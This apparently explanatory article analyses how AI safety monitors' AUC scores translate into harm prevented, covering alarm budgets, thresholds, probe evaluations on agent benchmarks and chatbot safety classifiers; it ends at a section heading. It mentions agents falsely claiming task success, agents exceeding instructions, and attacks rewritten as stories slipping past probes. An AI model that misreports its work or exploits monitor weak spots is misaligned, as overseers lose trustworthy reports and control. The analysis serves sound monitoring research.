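# From detector accuracy to harm prevented in deployed AI monitoring

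## How a detector's score becomes harm prevented

AI monitoring means checking what AI systems and their users do for signs of harm. Chatbot companies screen conversations for requests about weapons or signs that a user is in danger. Developers watch AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with software tools) for unauthorised actions, and social media platforms score posts against their rules. Hospitals use similar monitors to find patients who are about to get worse. A monitor is any system that scores activity for possible harm. It can be a classifier, which is a program that sorts cases into categories, or a probe, which is a small classifier applied to the internal activity of an AI model. It can also be a language model instructed to judge what it reads, or a person.

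Developers usually judge a monitor by how well it ranks harmful cases above harmless ones, which they often report as a single number called AUC. But a monitor with an excellent AUC can still prevent very little harm, because several other things have to go right. The case has to reach the monitor and score high enough to raise a flag. Someone then has to read the flag, judge it correctly and act in time. The action has to work, and the harm has to be one that nothing else would have stopped.

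### Scores, thresholds and flags

A monitor gives each case a score, and a higher score means a more suspicious case. The operator then picks a threshold, and the monitor flags the cases that score above it. Until the operator picks a threshold, the monitor flags no cases and its scores affect no one.

Two rates describe how the monitor behaves at a given threshold. The detection rate, also called recall, sensitivity or the true positive rate, is the share of harmful cases that it flags. The false alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both, so an operator who wants to catch more harmful cases must accept more false alarms.

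The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate at every possible threshold. AUC, also written AUROC, is the area under that curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) sets out this interpretation alongside 31 other measures. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

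Suppose a chatbot service handles a million conversations a day, of which 100 are harmful, and its monitor has an AUC of 0.95. To get from there to a number of catches one has to assume something about how the scores spread out. The usual assumption is a pair of normal curves (bell curves), one for the harmless conversations and one, further to the right, for the harmful ones. If the two curves are equally wide, the AUC fixes the distance between their centres, by a formula that appears in *Algorithmic Insurance* (2021):

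distance = √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUC)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, the unit of width for a bell curve. For an AUC of 0.95, the distance is 2.33 standard deviations.

If the operator accepts a 1% false alarm rate, the threshold goes 2.33 standard deviations above the centre of the harmless curve, because 1% of a bell curve lies above that point. The harmful curve happens to be centred there too, so half of the harmful conversations score above the threshold, and the monitor catches 50 of the 100. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless conversations, or about 10,000 false alarms a day.

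### What AUC leaves out

Whoever opens those flags finds one harmful conversation in roughly every 200. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful (medicine calls it positive predictive value), and here it is 50 out of 10,049, or 0.5%. The reason is the base rate, the share of all cases that are harmful, which in this service is 1 in 10,000. Bayes' rule connects the quantities:

precision = (detection rate × base rate) ÷ [detection rate × base rate + false alarm rate × (1 − base rate)]

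With the example's numbers, this is 0.00005 ÷ (0.00005 + 0.009999). It is quicker to calculate with odds. Harmful conversations are 50 times as likely as harmless ones to draw a flag (50% against 1%), so a flag multiplies the odds of harm by 50. That is strong evidence, but the odds started at 1 to 9,999, so they rise only to about 1 to 200.

The same monitor, at the same threshold, has a precision of 98% on a test set in which half the conversations are harmful. Its AUC is 0.95 in both settings, because AUC is based on pairs of one harmful and one harmless case and does not depend on how common each kind is. Developers who work with balanced data can therefore get an accurate AUC but badly misjudge how many of the flags sent to reviewers will be correct. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) point out in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* that developers of medical scores often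 train them on deliberately balanced data, and that neither AUC nor plain accuracy adequately reflects the move to a real population. A related mistake is to take the detection rate, which is the chance of a flag given harm, for the precision, which is the chance of harm given a flag and the number a reviewer needs. *In Machine Learning Predictions for Health Care the Confusion Matrix* (2018) treats this as an error of reasoning that people are prone to make when they use the ROC curve.

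A detector's score also leaves out staff time. An alarm budget is the number of alarms that an operator can review or act on. If the chatbot service's staff can review 500 flags a day, the threshold must rise to about 3.3 standard deviations above the centre of the harmless curve. The false alarm rate there is roughly 1 in 2,000, and the monitor catches 16 or 17 harmful conversations instead of 50. Precision improves to 3.3%.

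The operator could instead keep the threshold and have staff read 500 of the 10,049 flags in no particular order. They would then find two or three harmful conversations a day. Low-value flags would crowd out high-value ones, an effect that *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) calls cannibalization. In the paper's model, an algorithm nudges people to request a service with limited places. Each of 100 people has a 10% chance of requesting it unprompted and a 60% chance after a nudge. Flagging the top 40 produces 30 requests on average. If there are 40 places, ten stay empty, so the operator should flag 60 people. If there are only 10 places and the provider hands them out at random, the operator should flag 30. The right threshold therefore depends on the number of places and on how people respond, and a ROC curve shows neither.

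In real data, a limited alert budget can miss many bad outcomes even when they are common. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements* reports on a model that predicts deaths within 30 days among intensive-care patients. With a budget of 10 alerts per 100 patients, the model found 52% of the deaths, at a precision of 55%. Finding 90% of the deaths required flagging 37 of every 100 patients. On a second database, the model found only 34% of the deaths with the same budget, and finding 90% required flagging three in four patients, too many for any ward to work with.

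The number of harmful conversations caught within the budget also depends on the shape of the ROC curve, which the AUC doesn't capture. The figure of 16 or 17 catches assumes that the two bell curves are equally wide. *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* (2018) gives formulas for the general case, which let us vary the widths while keeping the AUC at 0.95. If the harmful scores are twice as spread out as the harmless ones, many of them are very high, and a budget of 500 flags catches about 57 harmful conversations a day. If they are half as spread out, the same budget catches fewer than one. The difference comes from the far left of the ROC curve, where false alarms are very rare, and that region contributes almost nothing to the AUC.

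A monitor with a lower AUC can be the better one to deploy. Chan and colleagues ran simulations calibrated to early-warning data on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from eight New York hospitals. A model with an AUC of 0.806 served up to 22.8% more patients in real need than one with 0.826, when each ran at its own best threshold. This can happen when the two ROC curves cross, because AUC counts all thresholds equally, including many that nobody would use.

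Finally, both kinds of error vary in how much harm they do. A false alarm may take thirty seconds of a reviewer's time or send police to somebody's door, and a missed case may be a rude message or a death. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Doctors often recommend advanced surgery when the risk is at least 10%, which means they accept up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one that a patient needs. That is a medical judgement and doesn't depend on how well the model ranks patients. AUC also doesn't measure whether the scores are accurate as probabilities. Dividing every ADNEX estimate by 100 would leave the ranking and the AUC unchanged, but even a woman at extreme risk would then fall below the 10% threshold and be advised against the operation.

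A false alarm rate also depends on the unit over which alarms are counted, which might be a message, a tool call, a session or a hospital stay. A rate of 1% per message can be far higher per conversation, because any message in a long conversation could trigger a false alarm. For this reason, *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) defines the false alarm risk over a whole sequence of steps.

### The dispute over AUC

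*The Misuse of AUC*, a 2023 paper by Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, gathers complaints of this sort. Baker, Bosch and colleagues replied in *On Fixing the Right Problems in Predictive Analytics*, arguing that many of the complaints would apply to any metric used alone or carelessly. Most of their reply holds up. One disputed example concerned models that predicted which pupils would drop out of school. The predictions were good, but the interventions that followed did not work, and nobody had trained the educators to use the dashboard. Baker and colleagues ask how a different metric would have helped, and it is hard to see how it would.

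They also defend AUC on its own merits. Accuracy, the share of all cases that a classifier gets right, depends on the base rate, and in the chatbot example a monitor that never flags anything is 99.99% accurate. AUC has the same meaning and the same chance level of 0.5 on any dataset, so researchers can use it to compare detectors before choosing a threshold. Van Calster and colleagues go further and see no grounds for calling AUC misleading even when harmful cases are rare. AUC measures ranking, and they recommend that developers report it, but they are just as firm that no AUC, however high, makes a model useful.

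The two groups disagree about partial AUC, which measures the area under only part of the curve. Baker and colleagues propose it for cases where some thresholds matter more than others. Van Calster and colleagues argue that it has no basis in decision theory, because the lowest tolerable detection rate depends on the base rate and the false alarm rate, so any fixed cut-off for the partial area is arbitrary. This objection is much weaker for a monitor with a known alarm budget, because the budget determines which part of the curve matters. In that case, however, a single point on the curve is enough, so partial AUC is unnecessary.

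*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) restates a deeper objection that goes back to the statistician David Hand. When scores are calibrated probabilities, AUC is equivalent to an average of the losses from both kinds of error over many possible thresholds, and each threshold reflects a different view of how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. The weights in that average come from the model's own distribution of scores, so how much a missed cancer counts relative to a false alarm may differ from one model to another. Defenders can correctly answer that AUC, read as the chance of a correct ranking, doesn't weigh the two errors at all, but that answer no longer works once someone uses the ranking to choose which monitor to deploy.

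Flores and colleagues also sort metrics by the decision they suit. If the operator will act on a fixed number of top-scoring cases but does not yet know the number, AUC is a sensible choice. If the number is known, the operator should look at precision or detection among that many top cases. If the operator decides each case separately and knows how much a miss matters relative to a false alarm, the right measure is net benefit, explained below. Practice does not closely follow this scheme. Flores and colleagues used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three conferences in 2024, and found that accuracy was the most common metric at the two general conferences and AUC was the most common at the one devoted to health.

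The disagreement is narrower than the titles suggest, since none of these writers treats AUC as a measure of benefit. AUC is useful early on, before the operator knows the budget. If the score curves are equally wide, a higher AUC means more catches at every threshold, and raising it from 0.95 to 0.99 would increase the catches within 500 flags from 16 or 17 to about 49. Once the budget is known, the detection rate at that budget is the better measure. Research on overseeing untrusted AI models already tends to score a monitor by the safety it achieves at a fixed audit budget. A monitor with a high AUC can still miss many cases at a given budget. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a monitor with an AUC of 0.957 had a detection rate of only 64% at a false alarm budget of 5%.

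### The chain from flag to prevented harm

Even the detection rate at the right budget stops at the flag. What comes after it is a product of shares:

harms prevented = harmful cases × coverage × detection rate at the threshold × share of flags read × share judged correctly × share where the action works in time × share that nothing else would have stopped

Coverage is the share of relevant activity that the monitor sees. Each later share applies only to the cases that got through the earlier steps. In the chatbot example, suppose the monitor sees everything and staff read all 500 flags. Suppose also that reviewers recognise 80% of the harmful conversations they read, that the action they take works in half of those cases, and that nothing else would have stopped the harm in two thirds of the cases where it works. The last three figures are invented, but none is pessimistic.

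| Step | Share that gets through | Harmful conversations left per day |
|---|---|---|
| All harmful conversations | | 100 |
| The monitor sees the conversation | 100% | 100 |
| The score passes the threshold | 16.5% | 16.5 |
| Staff read the flag | 100% | 16.5 |
| The reviewer recognises the harm | 80% | 13.2 |
| The action works in time | 50% | 6.6 |
| Nothing else would have stopped the harm | 67% | 4.4 |

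The monitor prevents between four and five harms a day, less than a twentieth of the total, even though its AUC is 0.95 and staff read every flag they get.

Because the shares multiply, the same proportional gain at any step prevents the same number of harms. Only 27% of catches make it through the last three steps, so even a detector that flagged all 100 harmful conversations and put them in front of the same staff would prevent 27 harms. Making the action work every time instead of half the time would double the 4.4 harms prevented, with no change to the detector.

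The steps also affect one another. A lower threshold raises the detection rate but, with a fixed staff, reduces the share of flags that reviewers read. It can also worsen their judgement by causing alarm fatigue, in which people become less attentive and responsive because most alarms they see are false or trivial. An operator who estimates each share separately, under its own best conditions, and then multiplies them will overestimate the harm prevented.

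Jung, Kashyap and colleagues (2020) quantified several of these steps at Stanford Hospital in *A framework for making predictive models useful in practice*. Their model estimated which newly admitted patients were likely to die within a year, so that doctors could offer them a conversation about the care they wanted. It had an AUC of 0.86 when compared with the judgement of an experienced palliative-care nurse, who had reviewed the charts without seeing the model's output. They then simulated 5,000 days on the ward by resampling 178 patients, and compared the benefit with a best case in which every correct flag led to a conversation.

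When the doctors had time for only one conversation a day, just under half of the best-case benefit remained. When 30% of suitable patients could not have the conversation for non-clinical reasons, such as having already declined one, a little under three quarters remained. Most stays were short, so when a conversation took two days on average to complete, many patients went home first and the benefit fell to about 75%. With 10% of patients out of reach, three conversations a day and a two-day average combined, 66% of the benefit remained. The best remedy was a follow-up clinic, which required no change to the model. Reaching half of the missed patients after discharge raised the figure to 76%, a larger gain than adding time for one more conversation a day on the ward. These results come from a simulation that measured benefit as money saved and took the savings from one older trial, so the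 percentages are rough. The model was held fixed throughout, and the losses came from staffing and discharge times.

The last share in the chain, added catches, is the easiest to forget. These are harmful cases that the monitor stops and that nothing else would have stopped. A chatbot may refuse a dangerous request on its own, and a nurse may notice a failing patient before the alert arrives. In both cases the monitor's records show a success, but the outcome would have been the same without the monitor. Counting added catches therefore requires a comparison with what would happen without it. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) counts the harmful prompts that a monitor catches beyond those the AI model refuses, at the same number of false alarms. *Expected clinical utility of automatable prediction models* makes a similar comparison for palliative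 care. Its decision tree allows for doctors who do the right thing without an alert, which lowers the estimate of what the alerts are worth.

### Subtracting the harm from false alarms

The monitor also raises about 483 false alarms a day. If each one takes only a minute of a reviewer's time, the service may consider that worthwhile to prevent 4.4 harms. But reviewers also uphold some false alarms by mistake. If they do so for just 2%, about ten innocent users a day face a ban or a report, compared with the 13 users whom reviewers identify correctly. The monitor does more good than harm only if the average false alarm does less than 1/110 as much damage as a prevented harm would have done.

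Decision curve analysis, a method that Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced in medicine in 2006, turns this weighing into a formula. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives it in terms of counts:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)

TP is the number of harmful cases flagged (true positives), FP the number of false alarms, n the number of all cases, and p the lowest risk at which one would act. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, explain p through a doctor who would carry out no more than ten biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer. This doctor's p is 10%. At that risk, nine patients have a needless biopsy for each cancer found, so the doctor treats a missed cancer as nine times worse than a needless biopsy. The fraction p/(1 − p), here one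 ninth, converts false alarms into true positives like an exchange rate. Vickers and colleagues compare net benefit to the profit of a wine importer who buys in euros and sells in dollars. Flagging no cases has a net benefit of zero, so a monitor with a negative net benefit is worse than no monitor.

Suppose the chatbot service considers a conversation worth reading only if it has at least a 1% chance of being harmful. The exchange rate is then 1/99, meaning each false alarm cancels 1/99 of the value of a catch. At the 1% false alarm rate, the 9,999 false alarms cancel the value of 101 catches, but the monitor makes only 50. Net benefit is −0.000051, a loss equivalent to 51 catches per million conversations. At the stricter threshold with 500 flags, net benefit is +0.000012, equivalent to finding about 12 harmful conversations per million with no false alarms.

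A service using the same monitor but more worried about missing harm might set p at 0.1%. The looser threshold is then better, with the equivalent of 40 catches compared with 16 for the stricter one, provided the service can find people to read 10,000 flags.

The result now depends on what a catch is worth. In ordinary decision curve analysis, the threshold probability p already accounts for how well the treatment works, so a less effective treatment requires a higher p. Vickers and colleagues give the example of a drug that causes a serious side effect in 1% of patients. If the drug cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth, and the side effect is as bad as a heart attack, it makes sense only for patients whose heart attack risk is at least 10%. If it cuts the risk by a fifth, the threshold falls to 5%.

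The same reasoning changes the conclusion about the chatbot monitor. Suppose the operator would accept 99 false alarms to prevent one harm. Each catch prevents only 0.27 of a harm on average, because reviewers miss some cases, some actions fail, and something else would have stopped some of the harms. The operator should therefore accept only about 26 false alarms per catch, which puts p at 3.6%. At that p, the threshold that fills the staff's day has a negative net benefit, because it prevents 4.4 harms but its false alarms are as bad as 4.9. The best threshold is higher and produces around 110 flags a day. It catches eight harmful conversations and prevents about two harms, for a net benefit equivalent to preventing a little over one harm. It also leaves the reviewers idle for most of their shift.

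If the service pays those reviewers anyway, and a false alarm does nothing to the user, a flag costs almost nothing and the staff may as well read all 500. The standard formula handles this kind of budget question badly. *Expected clinical utility of automatable prediction models* avoids the problem by tying the threshold to the number of alerts the staff can handle and valuing the outcomes separately.

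## Monitors for AI agents: good ranking, few usable alarms

An AI agent may take dozens of steps to finish one task, and a monitor that checks every step can raise a false alarm at each one. Developers therefore need monitors that use little enough compute to run all the time and raise few enough false alarms that people still act on the alarms they get. Activation probes meet the first requirement, but the evidence that they can meet the second and still catch most of the harm is much weaker.

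### What a probe reads

When a language model processes text, each of its layers turns every token (a word or piece of a word) into a long list of numbers called activations. An activation probe takes these numbers as input. The simplest probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results for each token, averages these sums over all the tokens and converts the average into a score between 0 and 1. Developers fit the weights to examples labeled, for example, as harmful or harmless.

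Probes add little computation because they use activations the model computes anyway. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that match language-model classifiers at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Google has since deployed such probes in Gemini to look for requests for help with cyberattacks. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) tests probes on "high-stakes" conversations, in which a model's output could have serious real-world consequences. The best probe had an average AUC above 0.95 on development data. On the test data, at a 1% false alarm rate, it found 43% of the high-stakes cases, while the best language model found 55%.

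### Gao's four tests

In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Xueping Gao of Alibaba Cloud used four existing datasets to test whether probes with good AUCs would work as alarms. In Models Under Pressure, by McKenzie and colleagues, the monitor has to recognise high-stakes inputs. In LASR, it has to predict whether a small Llama model will refuse a request before the model writes anything. AgentDojo tests prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in data that an agent retrieves with a tool, and the monitor has to predict whether the agent will carry them out. In ST-WebAgentBench, an agent operates customer-management software through a browser, and the monitor has to predict before each action whether the task will fail. Of the four, AgentDojo comes closest to measuring a harm.

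For each dataset, Gao compared a monitor that reads only the visible text, a monitor that reads activations, and a joint monitor that uses both. The text monitor was a strong baseline because it included forecasts by a larger language model in three of the four settings. Gao trained the monitors on one part of the data and used harmless cases from a separate part to set thresholds for false alarm budgets of 5% and 10%. Gao accepted a threshold only if those cases gave 95% confidence that the true false alarm rate was within the budget, then applied it unchanged to the test cases. Gao fixed the whole procedure before generating any test results for the two agent datasets, but earlier test results for the other two were already known.

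| Setting and monitor | AUC | False alarms, 5% budget | Detected, 5% budget | False alarms, 10% budget | Detected, 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure, joint | 0.957 | 0.7% | 64% | 2.3% | 74% |
| LASR, joint | 0.935 | 2.4% | 72% | 9.1% | 78% |
| AgentDojo, activations at the last token | 0.803 | 0% | 5% | 18.7% | 53% |
| AgentDojo, joint | 0.799 | 0% | 3% | 20.0% | 58% |
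| AgentDojo, activations averaged over the text | 0.922 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 11% |
| ST-WebAgentBench, activations | 0.874 | no valid threshold | – | no valid threshold | – |

Gao set a target of 80% detection at both false-alarm budgets, and no monitor reached it. The target was the project's own choice, but the AgentDojo results would be poor by any standard. The monitor with an AUC of 0.922 found none of the 38 unsafe cases at the 5% budget. Thresholds meant to limit false alarms to 10% produced rates of 18.7% and 20% for the two main AgentDojo monitors.

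The detection rate of zero out of 38 can't be compared directly with the AUC of 0.922, because the AUC compares single attempts at a task, while the detection rate counts cases of up to ten attempts each. Gao had also designated this monitor as secondary, and with only 38 cases, the true detection rate could be as high as 9%. The main activation monitor gives a fairer picture. Its AUC, counted per case, was 0.80. If the scores for the two kinds of case followed equally wide bell curves, that AUC would give a detection rate of about a third at 5% false alarms, but the monitor found only two cases out of 38.

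### False alarms per step and per task

Gao grouped ten attempts into one case because an operator who lets an agent retry a task may have to deal with an alarm on any attempt. The grouping greatly affects the false alarm rate.

Suppose the monitor flags a harmless step with probability p. The step then passes without an alarm with probability 1 − p. If the steps are independent, all n steps of a harmless task pass without an alarm with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one false alarm is therefore:

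false alarm rate per task = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 5%, the chance of at least one false alarm is 23% for a five-step task, 40% for ten steps and 64% for twenty.

Steps in the same task are rarely independent. If the monitor reacts to something that stays in view throughout, such as a suspicious file name, it flags either all the steps or none, and the false alarm rate per task stays at 5%. If no task has more than one false alarm, ten steps give a rate of 50%. In general, the rate per task lies between p and n × p (capped at 100%), where p is the false alarm rate per step and n is the number of steps. Alarms within a task usually have causes in common, so the true rate for ten steps is probably below the 40% expected if steps were independent. But the operator can't work out how far below from the rate per step alone, however many steps were used to measure it.

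One remedy is to divide the false alarm rate allowed per task by the number of steps, which *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) describes as the standard correction. This works however false alarms are correlated across steps, but the monitor catches far fewer harmful steps. A monitor like the chatbot service's, with an AUC of 0.95 and equally wide score curves for harmful and harmless steps, catches 75% of harmful steps at a 5% false alarm rate per step. To guarantee a rate of at most 5% per task over ten steps, the operator has to allow only 0.5% per step, and the monitor then catches 40%.

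*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* avoids much of this loss by setting the threshold on whole sequences. The operator sets it from the most suspicious score in each harmless sequence, which accounts for any correlation between steps. In tests on recorded attacks against a chatbot, this method kept false alarms within the chosen limit. Detection levelled off below 80% because the scores came from a general safety classifier. On another dataset, with a classifier trained for that task, detection was close to 100%.

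A sequence can still be too small a unit if one task involves several. Gao reanalysed the AgentDojo scores with different numbers of attempts per case, setting a new threshold each time. With one attempt, the text monitor found 5 of 14 unsafe cases at the 5% budget and raised no false alarms. With ten attempts, it found 2 of 38 and raised two false alarms. Hospitals have the same problem when software scores a patient repeatedly during one stay.

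### How many harmless examples a threshold needs

An operator who wants a 5% false alarm rate might take a sample of harmless cases and choose the threshold that exactly 5% of them exceed. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated this on 1,000 datasets and found that the actual false alarm rate was above 5% in about half of them. The highest scores in a sample vary a good deal by chance, so the chosen threshold is too low about as often as it is too high.

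To be safe, the operator has to set the threshold higher, and the highest threshold that the sample can support is its single highest score. That threshold still allows too many false alarms if every case in the sample happened to come from the lower 95% of all harmless scores. For m independent cases, the chance of this is 0.95 multiplied by itself m times. With 58 cases it is 5.1%, and with 59 it is 4.8%. An operator therefore needs at least 59 independent harmless cases to be 95% confident that the false alarm rate is no more than 5%. In general:

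m ≥ log δ ÷ log(1 − α)

Here α is the false alarm budget and δ is the accepted chance of exceeding it. At the same confidence, certifying a 10% budget takes 29 cases and certifying a 1% budget takes 299. The chatbot service with enough staff to review 500 flags a day needed a false alarm rate of about 1 in 2,000, which would take almost 6,000 harmless conversations to certify.

Nuclear engineers use the same number, commonly running a reactor simulation 59 times and taking the most extreme result as a limit, as Hallee and Metzroth (2017) describe in *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*. They also show that this limit is cautious. On bell-curve data, the highest of 59 results averaged 2.31 standard deviations above the centre, though only 5% of results lie above 1.64. Raising the threshold from 1.64 to 2.31 would reduce the share of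 harmful cases caught by the AUC 0.95 monitor from 75% to about half. With 181 examples, the operator can use the fifth-highest score, which averages 1.95, and the monitor would catch about 65%.

Part of the shortfall in the 64% result for Models Under Pressure comes from the small calibration sample. Gao had 69 harmless cases for setting the threshold, so only the highest score qualified for the 5% budget. The monitor then flagged 0.7% of harmless test inputs, well below the budget. With more calibration data, an operator could have used a lower threshold and caught more. Catching 64% at a false alarm rate of 0.7% is still a respectable result.

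The cases also have to be independent. The ST-WebAgentBench test runs produced 2,237 scored steps, but many of the steps came from the same run, and many of the runs came from variants of the same task. Gao's calibration data for this setting contained only 23 independent harmless tasks.

### Why the alarms fell short

The ST-WebAgentBench monitors never raised an alarm because, with only 23 harmless tasks for calibration, no threshold could qualify even for the 10% budget. Their false alarm rate of zero could therefore be mistaken for a success. Collecting more harmless tasks would fix the calibration problem, but it is unknown whether the monitors would then detect much.

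LASR had 372 harmless calibration cases, enough to place the threshold fairly precisely. But when Gao set the activation monitor at 5% without the safety margin, it found only 75% of the refusals. The rest scored no higher than the highest-scoring harmless requests. More calibration data can't fix this, because the monitor separates refusals from harmless requests poorly in the tail, the region of very high scores where the threshold has to be.

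Training the monitor differently might help. Gao trained it to do well only at false alarm rates up to 10%. At that limit, detection rose from 78% to 81% and false alarms fell from 8.7% to 6.7%, but the AUC also fell, from 0.934 to 0.918, so a developer choosing by AUC would have picked the worse alarm. The evidence is thin because Gao had already seen the test results, and a version trained for a 5% limit cut detection from 72% to 57%.

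The AgentDojo monitors had trouble separating harmful cases from harmless ones and handling a change in cases between calibration and testing. Gao used 100 harmless cases to set a threshold that should have kept false alarms below the 10% budget, but it flagged 14 of 75 harmless test cases. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would have been about 1 in 570. The test tasks evidently differed enough to raise the scores of harmless cases. An overall false-alarm rate can also hide a much higher rate in one group of cases. At the 5% budget, the text monitor flagged 2.7% of all harmless cases but 14% of those involving the messaging app Slack.

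Kramár and colleagues found much larger shifts when they trained probes on short prompts and tested them on prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. One probe's false alarm rate rose from 1.1% on short prompts to 82% on long ones. Another missed 10% of short attacks and 88% of long ones. The way a probe combines token scores probably explains both results. A probe that takes the highest score over all tokens has far more chances to raise a false alarm in a long text, like a monitor that checks many steps. A probe that averages over tokens can miss a short harmful request because hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens dilute its score.

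The paper's preferred probe averages within short windows and then takes the highest average. Its training data included no long prompts, yet it had a false alarm rate of 1.2% on long prompts and missed 3% of long attacks. This suggests that a better probe can cope with some shifts from its training data, but it still missed 42% of attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories to get past safeguards.

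### Comparing monitors at the same budget

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studies false success, in which an agent reports that it has completed a task when it hasn't. For example, an airline's agent might tell a customer that a refund has gone through when the database contains no refund. The main data are 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations, including 616 false successes. Advani compared two kinds of detector at a fixed budget: language-model judges, which read a conversation and decide whether the agent succeeded, and a much simpler detector that feeds the frequencies of words and word pairs into a set of decision trees.

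The detector had an AUC of 0.83 on unseen tasks, and the best judge had 0.64. An operator can tell from these figures that the detector ranks better, but not how much difference it would make to the people reading the flags. At a flag rate of 10%, the detector found 72% of the false successes and the best judge found 13%. The judges tended to accept an agent's confident closing message as evidence of success, and nearly all false successes end with one.

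The gap between the detector and the judge is real, but the comparison isn't quite fair because their test sets contained different shares of false successes. The published precisions, 50% for the detector and 58% for the judge, imply that false successes made up about 7% of the detector's test cases and about 45% of the judge's. At 45%, even a perfect judge that flags 10% of cases can find only about 22% of the false successes. False alarm rates allow a better comparison. The detector found 72% of false successes at a false alarm rate of about 5%, while the judge found 13% at about 8%, so the detector is still much better. The judge had higher precision only because its test set contained a larger share of false successes. On the detector's mix of cases, the judge's precision would have been about 11%.

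The 72% detection rate is probably too high for tasks that the detector hasn't seen. Joining its published operating points with straight lines gives an AUC of about 0.91, which is closer to the 0.94 it reached on tasks that were also in its training data than to the 0.83 it reached on unseen tasks. If the scores for the two classes follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.83 would mean a detection rate of about 40% at the same false alarm rate, still three times the judge's. The judges were also models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be harder to fool.

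Simple detectors don't beat language models in every test. In *StepShield* (2026), which tests monitors on agents that go beyond their instructions, a language-model judge did best. It caught 95% of the rogue runs at a false alarm rate of 5.6%. Since 8.1% of the runs were rogue, its precision was about 60%. A monitor that looked for fixed patterns caught 86% of the rogue runs but also flagged 78% of the harmless ones, so its precision was 9%, hardly better than picking runs at random.

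Other agent monitors fall between these extremes. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) found that 39% to 58% of the alarms from mainstream monitors were on safe runs. True and false alarms often had similar scores, so reviewers couldn't save much time by checking the highest-scoring alarms first.

*PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the better results. Its monitor predicts whether an agent's run will fail. The paper counts false alarms per run, so the rate doesn't compound over steps. With the threshold set for a 10% false alarm rate, the monitor caught between 56% and 93% of failing runs on average, depending on the benchmark. Some older methods also caught most of the failures on three of the four benchmarks, but their alarms came just before the run ended, too late for an operator to do much. A detection rate at a fixed false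 alarm rate is therefore most useful when reported with the time of the alarm.

### Where probes help

Gao says that activation monitors substantially improve detection at low false alarm rates in two of the four settings. At the 5% budget, adding activations to the text monitor raised detection by 26 percentage points on Models Under Pressure and by 11 points on LASR. On AgentDojo, activations added nothing, and at the 10% budget the joint monitor and the text monitor flagged the same unsafe cases.

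The AgentDojo result comes from 38 unsafe cases, two fewer than the minimum Gao had set in advance. Both agent tests used a single small model with seven billion parameters, and read only one of its layers. The study doesn't show whether monitors would do better or worse on the much larger models that companies now deploy as agents. It also didn't measure how long reviewers take, how much is lost when an agent is wrongly blocked, or how much harm an intervention prevents. Without these measurements, nobody can calculate the net benefit of any monitor in the table.

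Probes may be more useful as a first filter whose flags go to a language model instead of a person. A false alarm then uses only some computing time, so the operator can tolerate many more of them. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that their probes could be used this way at false alarm rates of 20% to 40%, where they catch far more than 43%. Kramár and colleagues used a probe to decide the clear cases and sent the uncertain 8% to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination made fewer errors than either the probe or the language model alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide. When a language model checks the probe's flags, only the cases it also flags have to fit within the reviewers' budget.

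## Safety classifiers in front of chatbots: catching what the model would refuse anyway

Companies usually protect a chatbot with two layers. They train the model to refuse harmful requests, and they add a separate classifier that can block a request before the model answers or cut off an answer partway through. OpenAI described both layers for its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. It trains the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as requests to steal credentials, and uses automated classifiers to detect signs of suspicious cyber activity.

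These classifiers block requests without a human reviewer, so no harm gets through because a flag went unread. The main loss between detection and harm prevented comes at the last step, because blocking a harmful request protects people only if the model would have answered it.

### A 90% detection rate with few added catches

Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000 harmful requests and the model would refuse 950 of them on its own. A classifier in front of the model catches 900 of the 1,000, a detection rate of 90%. If the model would have refused 885 of those 900 anyway, the classifier prevents only 15 harmful answers, and the other 35 harmful requests still get an answer.

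A second classifier catches 80% of each kind of request, so it stops 760 that the model would refuse and 40 that it would answer. It looks worse on a benchmark, but it prevents more than twice as many harmful answers. The number that matters is:

added catches = harmful requests × share the model answers × detection rate among answered requests

Flagging requests that the model would refuse anyway has some value. Models refuse inconsistently, so a request that fails once may succeed on the next try, and an operator can use repeated flags to find and ban an account. But the operator can get much the same information by logging the model's refusals.

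### Detection among the requests a model answers

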